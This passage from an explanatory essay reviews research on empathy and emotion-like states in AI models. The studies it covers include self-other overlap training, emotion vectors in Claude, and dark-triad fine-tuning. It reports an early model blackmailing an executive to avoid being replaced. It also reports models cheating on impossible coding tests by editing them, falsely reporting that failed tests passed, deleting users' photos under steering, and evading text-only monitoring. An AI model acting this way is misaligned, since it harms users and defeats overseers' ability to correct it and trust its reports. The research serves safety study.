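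Methods unrelated to empathy also change how much models deceive. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) used reinforcement learning over whole conversations to reduce deception. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes work that finds internal activity related to honesty and strengthens it directly. Training can also increase deception. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models towards narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and deceptive lies rose from about 34% to 48% of opportunities. None of these experiments used the same test as Carauleanu's group, so nobody can say which method works best.

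The link between overlap and honesty is also less clear than it seems from the deception rates. In Gemma, deception fell by more than 90 percentage points, but average overlap didn't change in one of the two main types of layer. The researchers then measured the other type, the attention layers, and found the expected increase. Since they had trained an attention layer directly, this increase is weak evidence that overlap caused the honesty.

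### Ignoring someone or caring about them

Carauleanu and colleagues also tested a simple game in which a blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal and a red agent doesn't. They first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the false landmark. Then they added overlap training, and the blue agent behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive. This result is stronger than the burglar test's in one respect, because the training reduced deception even though they were still rewarding it.

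But in this game, "self" meant the red agent was out of sight, and "other" meant it was nearby. Making the two alike teaches the blue agent to act as if it were alone, so it walks straight to the goal and the red agent can safely follow. In a game where the red agent needed rescuing, acting this way could be fatal to it. The group did add a term that kept the blue agent's movements close to what they had been before, to preserve useful distinctions.

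Human empathy involves more than overlap. If you hurt yourself and someone laughs at you, you probably become angry rather than cheerful. The brain must therefore take account of who the other person is and how they regard you, as Byrnes's circuit does with its friend-or-enemy variable. An accurate copy of someone's feelings can also lead to the wrong act if you lose track of whose feelings they are. For example, a doctor who mistook a patient's pain for her own might take the painkiller herself instead of giving it to the patient.

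Carauleanu's group checked for that confusion by asking the models where Bob would think an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. After overlap training, Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time and CalmeRys did 95.2% of the time, so the training had evidently left most of their cognitive empathy intact.

The group suggests extending the method to preferences, so that a model represents its own goals and its user's goals more similarly. The formula could cause trouble because the loss would be low whether the model adopted its user's goals or assumed that the user shared the model's goals.

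Overlap might also fade. The post *Against empathy-by-default* disputes the idea that empathy arises naturally in any brain that learns to predict its own rewards. According to that idea, a brain that has learned that a certain kind of situation is bad for itself makes the same prediction when someone else is in it. *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, a comment on the debate, accepts that this may happen at first but says the brain will learn to tell the two cases apart as it gets more information. For example, another person's hunger doesn't make you hungry. An AI that kept learning from its own rewards after overlap training might likewise unlearn the overlap, and its makers would have to keep renewing it.

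### Mirror neurons in a small game

Mirror neurons fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. In the master's thesis *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for something similar in very small networks, with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 50 units. The networks played Frog or Toad, two characters who lose energy on rough ground and get stuck when they run out. Neither can get far without the other. A player can give up one unit of energy so its partner gains two.

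Wyrick measured how much each unit's activity rose when Frog was in distress and when Toad was, and used the smaller increase as the unit's score. A unit that reacted only to Frog would therefore score zero or less. In one network, a unit's average activity was 0.003 when both were fine, 0.054 when Frog was stuck and 0.039 when Toad was. The increases were about 0.052 and 0.037, so the unit scored 0.037.

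Such units did appear, but they weren't the main reason the network helped. Four of them fed mostly into a unit that made Frog leap ahead to save itself. Another route, which led to helping, relied entirely on units that distinguished Toad's distress from Frog's. A third, which Wyrick regards as a form of affective empathy, combined both kinds of unit and also led to helping. The route that relied only on distinguishing the two characters' distress is more like seeing that a friend is in trouble and knowing what to do.

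Wyrick used a formula to label the best move in about six million game positions, and the networks learned to reproduce the labels, including "help", so they didn't arrive at helping on their own. The mirror-like activity was strongest early in training and declined as the networks got better at choosing the right move. It may therefore be a shortcut that a network uses before it has learned to distinguish the two characters well. Deleting the mirror-like units and counting how often the network still helped would be a more direct test than tracing its connections.

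### Predicting others and valuing them

In the 2026 active inference study, researchers chose a weight, λ, for how much an agent counts its partner's welfare. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which a brain chooses actions by minimising a quantity called expected free energy. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* applies it to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent scores each choice by

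(1 − λ) × own expected points + λ × partner's expected points

If it thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating has the higher score when

λ > (1 + p)/5

An agent with λ = 0 should therefore always defect, however well it predicts its partner. When two such agents modelled each other in the simulation, they never both cooperated. Two agents with λ = 0.6 cooperated with each other in 95% of rounds.

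An agent with λ = 0.6 is also easy to exploit. The right-hand side of the formula is never more than 0.4, so the agent prefers to cooperate even with a partner it knows will defect. When paired with a selfish agent, it cooperated almost every time and scored about 5 points a round less than its partner. Better predictions didn't help, because λ stayed the same whatever the agent learned about its partner. An engineer could lower λ for partners that exploit the agent, but would then need a rule for deciding who deserves less concern.

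Little of this depends on the brain. In these experiments, the expected free energy is the expected points with a minus sign, apart from a bonus in some versions for learning about the partner. A program with no connection to neuroscience could use the same formula and would make the same choices. The weight on the other's welfare produced the behavior, as the coupling term did in Yoshida and Man's hungry agents.

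In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) study how an AI could tell that something in its surroundings is an agent and what it is trying to do. They object that overlap training relies mainly on intuition and requires researchers to find the right "self" and "other" activity in the model. Their alternative follows the theory that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. An AI first learns a task of its own, then tries to explain what it observes as the behaviour of an agent built much like itself.

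In an experiment by Kuhn and colleagues, an agent that had learned to collect food watched another agent walk to one edge of a 15-by-15 grid while a decoy moved at random. The observer learned to imitate the purposeful agent and ignore the decoy. After 35 episodes it did far better than random movement and nearly as well as the agent it had watched. The experiment did not test whether the observer would help anyone. Kuhn and colleagues hope to combine the two agents' goals into a shared plan later, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give each agent's goals, as the other researchers did when they chose λ.

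### Learning values with human-like concepts

The clearest benefit from human likeness appeared in an experiment that used no brain data. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) asked whether an AI learns people's values faster if its judgments of which things are similar match theirs. The idea is that a robot punished for stealing sweets should also learn at once not to steal money.

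With one example to learn from, the simplest version of their method predicts the value of a new act as

predicted value = similarity to the known act × value of the known act

Suppose stealing sweets has a value of −10. A person might rate stealing money as 0.8 similar to it and buying sweets as 0.2 similar. The predicted values are then −8 for stealing money and −2 for buying sweets. A system that relied mostly on the word "sweets" might reverse these similarities, so it would rate buying sweets as worse than stealing money.

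In one study, people rated the morality of 50 acts and how similar the acts were to one another. The researchers then collected similarity ratings from about 20 language models, gave each model's ratings to a simple learning agent, and rewarded the agent according to the human moral ratings. Each agent learned on 25 of the acts and then chose among the other 25. Agents given similarity ratings closer to people's chose better acts and made fewer immoral choices along the way. The same was generally true for ten different values, including honesty and fairness.

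This experiment comes closer than the others to showing that likeness to humans itself matters. As a control, the researchers rewarded agents for the length of an act's description, and human-like similarities were no longer the best, so they don't simply help with everything. In a separate simulation, an agent with sufficiently poor similarities did worse than one that used none. But that simulation computed the correct similarities from the moral scores themselves, which almost guaranteed that they would help. In the experiment with people, the models also differed in other ways, and those with more human-like similarities may just have been better models.

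The likeness is to people's concepts, which a model can learn from human text, not to any brain mechanism. Wynn and colleagues call this likeness helpful but not sufficient. Their agents' only goal was to earn the human ratings, so the experiment shows how quickly an agent with that goal can learn what people value. It can't show whether an agent with another goal would use the same knowledge to help people or to manipulate them.

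## Whether AI develops emotion-like mechanisms without copying the brain

Language models may learn something like emotions from text, just as the models in Wynn's experiment learned human-like concepts. An angry customer and a satisfied one write different letters, so a model predicts human writing better if it tracks what the writer feels. Developers later train the model to play a helpful assistant, and whatever it uses to predict angry or desperate characters may affect how the assistant behaves. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

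### Turning emotions into directions

The team listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who felt that way. The researchers fed the stories back through the model, recorded its internal activity and calculated

emotion vector = average activity in that emotion's stories − average activity across all the emotions

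Suppose the model had only two units, with average activities of 5 and 2 in the "desperate" stories and 3 and 2 across all the emotions. Subtracting the second pair from the first would give a "desperate" vector of (2, 0), so high activity in the first unit would be a sign of desperation. The team also removed from each vector any patterns that were prominent in unemotional text. Researchers can add a vector to the model's activity while it is working, or subtract it, which they call steering.

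To test whether vectors built from stories respond only to gloomy vocabulary, the team wrote messages that were identical except for a number. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol, a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, and the "calm" vector became less active.

They also had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and used the choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Steering the model toward "blissful" while it read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, that would mean choosing the activity about 77% of the time instead of 50%. Steering toward "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points. Steering is therefore better evidence of cause than a brain scan, and unlike a lesion, it can be undone.

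### Blackmail and cheating

In a staged scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It read that another AI would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering the model toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering it the other way reduced the rate to 0%. The version that Anthropic released rarely blackmails anyone.

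Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that moderately activating the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but strongly activating it made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, as if the model had lost some hesitation. This result most resembles Elliot's case, because conduct got worse when an emotion-like state was reduced.

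The team found a similar pattern in programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to add up lists of numbers impossibly fast. "Desperate" rose after each failure, peaked as the model considered a shortcut that worked only on the test lists, and fell once the shortcut passed. The model cheated more often when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and less often when they strengthened "calm". When they weakened "calm", the model's written reasoning filled with outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", the model sometimes cheated while its reasoning still read as composed and methodical, so someone monitoring only the text could have missed the warning sign.

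In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried this on three models from other developers. On a programming task with contradictory tests, one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, cheated 97% of the time by editing the tests. Subtracting "desperation" reduced this to 64%, and subtracting a vector for a task going badly reduced it to 39%. The researchers had built the second vector from stories about jobs such as tuning pianos and growing tomatoes. A random vector made no difference, but subtracting "nostalgia" lowered the rate to 83%, so some of the effect may come from disturbing any emotion. On a second task, adding "desperation" raised cheating from 41% to 83%.

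When the researchers subtracted twice as much of the task vector, Qwen stopped cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it still reported that failed tests had passed. It also got worse at mathematics, so the larger subtraction may have impaired the model more generally. Still, a developer who tried to make a model honest by suppressing its distress might get one that no longer detects its own failures.

These states are only part of the explanation for cheating. The doses that worked were about ten times larger than the natural rise before Qwen cheats, and 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the state was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Anthropic suggests watching for spikes in "desperate" as an early warning, but an alarm set at a fixed level would often go off in runs without cheating.

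### Representing an emotion and having one

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat as a person with an emotion would, and that internal representations of the emotion cause this behavior. They stress that this doesn't imply the model feels anything. They also didn't find lasting activity that corresponds to a mood. These representations mostly track whatever emotion matters for the words being written, so while Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions.

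The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that critics on social media accused the company of treating a machine as a person. Anthropic had already said that calling the model "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern of activity that affects its behaviour. That is a fair defence of the word, but it doesn't settle whether the pattern is an emotion.

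Goldenberg and Gross, who study emotion, think Claude's emotion vectors only represent concepts. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's vectors change what it writes in the way any other part of the context does, without reorganising how it works. They don't think emotion requires a body or a biological brain, and say a crowd can be afraid if its collective attention narrows and it makes decisions faster. They agree with functionalists that the material doesn't matter, but think Claude fills only part of emotion's functional role.

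The results from Qwen partly answer Goldenberg and Gross. Moderate steering changed how long the model kept trying honest solutions but not how reliably it recognised that the tests were impossible, which looks like a change in motivation. Goldenberg and Gross also object that Claude's vectors are consistent, whereas the same human emotion produces different brain activity on different occasions. This objection is weaker, because a machine might do the same job more uniformly.

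Elan Barenholtz raises a different doubt in *World Properties without World Models* (2026). He used a technique that predates modern language models, representing each word by a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. He averaged these lists over stories written under Anthropic's instructions, which forbid naming the emotion. The averages ignore word order and involve no understanding of the story, yet they identified the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, against about 8% for guessing. Reading an emotion from a model's activity is therefore weak evidence that the model has anything more than word associations. But these averages can't explain the Tylenol result, where only a number changed, and Barenholtz accepts that his method can't test the steering results.

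Even steering may not show that a model has an emotion of its own. *Functional Emotion Without Character* points out that a model uses the concept of desperation to predict text, so strengthening the concept would change the text whether or not the model had any such emotion. A state that tracks what has happened to the system itself would be better evidence. The task vector in *Breaking Bad* partly meets this standard. It rose as researchers told the models that their solution had failed more times, but not when the researchers increased another number in the same message. However, the models learned of these failures by reading about them, as they would learn of a character's failures.

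### Harm to the model and harm to the user

People who think AI needs affective empathy would want to know whose suffering a model's internal states respond to. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) built a "pain" vector for each of 25 models and tested it on conversations with users. On a scale where 0 is the average for all the conversations, the pain score was +0.43 when the user insulted, rejected or manipulated the model. It was −0.60 when the user described their own suffering, lower than the −0.35 for ordinary conversations. When the researchers rewrote the insults so that users aimed them at themselves, the score's rise above ordinary conversations shrank by about half.

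This looks like what Damasio's side would expect from a machine without affective empathy, but the vectors for fear and negative emotion responded more to the user's suffering than to mistreatment of the model. In Anthropic's study, the "loving" vector also rose just before Claude replied to people in various moods. Tagliabue and colleagues add that the pain vector may track whoever is about to speak, rather than the model in particular.

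The researchers then used steering to strengthen "pain" in three Qwen models, after training them to stop denying that they could feel it. When choosing between buttons, the steered models pressed ones described as deleting the user's photos, another model or themselves in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without steering. They did this even when the button offered no relief, so a desire to escape the state doesn't seem to explain their choices. If this state is anything like pain, increasing it made the models more destructive rather than more considerate.

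### Training models to be callous

In another experiment, Damasio's co-author Kaplan and his colleagues directly changed the models' answers about empathy. They reported it in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, published in March 2026. The dark triad consists of the personality traits narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others for gain). The group first gave 318 people questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games. People with stronger dark traits tended to have less affective empathy, while more narcissistic people tended to score higher on cognitive empathy.

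The group then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, giving them a small amount of extra training on personality questionnaires with the most extreme answers filled in. The Machiavellian set had only 36 questions. The psychopathy set had 64, but OpenAI's usage rules barred 20 of them for its models. The group trained other copies on the opposite answers, making 56 trained models in all.

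Afterwards the models took an empathy test that wasn't in the training data. One of its scales measures pleasure at other people's suffering, and a higher score means less pleasure. Scores run from 1 to 5.

| Extra training | Cognitive empathy | Absence of pleasure at others' suffering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 4.64 |
| Machiavellian | 3.63 | 2.39 |
| Psychopathic | 3.84 | 2.89 |
| Narcissistic | 4.16 | 3.17 |

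Scores for sympathy, the other affective scale, fell too. The models therefore changed in roughly the way people with these traits differ from others.

The models' answers to moral dilemmas changed in a similar way. Models trained on all three traits approved 71.9% of harms that did some good overall, compared with 49.6% for untrained models, and 44.3% of harms that did no good, compared with 22.3%. Roughly estimated with the formulas from the trolley studies, the models' concern for outcomes (U) barely changed, from about 0.27 to 0.28, while their aversion to causing harm (D) fell by nearly half, from 0.69 to 0.39.

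In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one narrow task makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. The Dark Triad paper cites experiments in which models became toxic after training on insecure code, and others in which training on wrong answers to trivia questions led to hate speech. Fine-tuning may activate a bad character that the model had already learned from human writing, along with that character's other habits.

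Kaplan's group thinks low affective empathy removes a restraint on harming people. But if training activates a whole character, the low empathy scores may be another part of that character. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it never changed affective empathy alone. Researchers could train a model only to report more sympathy, then see whether it also lied less.

### What a questionnaire measures in a model

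When a person says that other people's misery never cheers them up, they are drawing on years of experience, though they may be lying. A model doesn't have that experience, and its answer may be the one its training favours or the one that fits a character it is playing.

Before the extra training, the models scored higher on both affective scales than on cognitive empathy. The sociopathy argument depends on the opposite pattern, which *Heartificial Intelligence* found with other tests. If both results reflected how much empathy language models have, they should agree more closely. Developers train assistants to sound kind, so the high affective scores may measure only how kind the models sound.

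The models also scored highest on Machiavellianism whichever dark trait they were trained for, including psychopathy and narcissism. Psychopathy scores rose the most from their starting point, but a test meant to separate three traits should distinguish them more clearly. The models may have learned to play a generally nasty person.

Kaplan's group argues that the models had learned more than a list of answers, because the test questions were new and the models' choices about harm and lying also changed. This rules out simple memorisation, but an actor who had studied psychopaths could also answer new questions convincingly, and the models' moral choices were only numbers typed in reply to short scenarios. A better test would check whether the scores predict what a model does over a long task when it controls something that matters. These models would be poor subjects for that test, because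 training on short answers had made them worse at following instructions.

### Learned from human writing

Functionalists can take the steering results as support, because some of Claude's internal states play part of the role that desperation and calm play in people, even though Claude has no brain or body. Goldenberg and Gross would say that too much of that role is missing.

Damasio's supporters can point out that behavior depended on affect-like states even in a machine not designed to have them. They would add that Claude's desperation lacks the bodily stakes that Man and Damasio wanted machines to have. But the steering experiments show only that these states influence current models, and another design might behave well without them.

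Byrnes's argument is about AI that gets its motives mainly from rewards, so emotion-like states that a model has absorbed from text are weak evidence against it. The results matter least to researchers who study the brain to learn what people value, because the vectors describe the model and not its users.

None of these models developed emotion-like mechanisms independently of humans. Putnam's octopuses evolved complex brains separately from mammals, but Claude's "desperate" vector comes largely from text by people who had felt desperate. The similarity to human emotion may therefore reflect how much of our psychology is recorded in writing, rather than a tendency of any capable mind to develop such states.

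Learning emotion-like mechanisms from human writing may be an advantage for developers, since they can choose the text. Anthropic suggests including more examples of people who stay composed under pressure. But to find out whether AI needs anything like emotion, researchers would have to study a system that wasn't trained on human writing and see whether a state like desperation appeared as it failed and changed what it did next. Yoshida and Man's agents weren't trained on human writing, but they don't provide this test because their designers built hunger into them.
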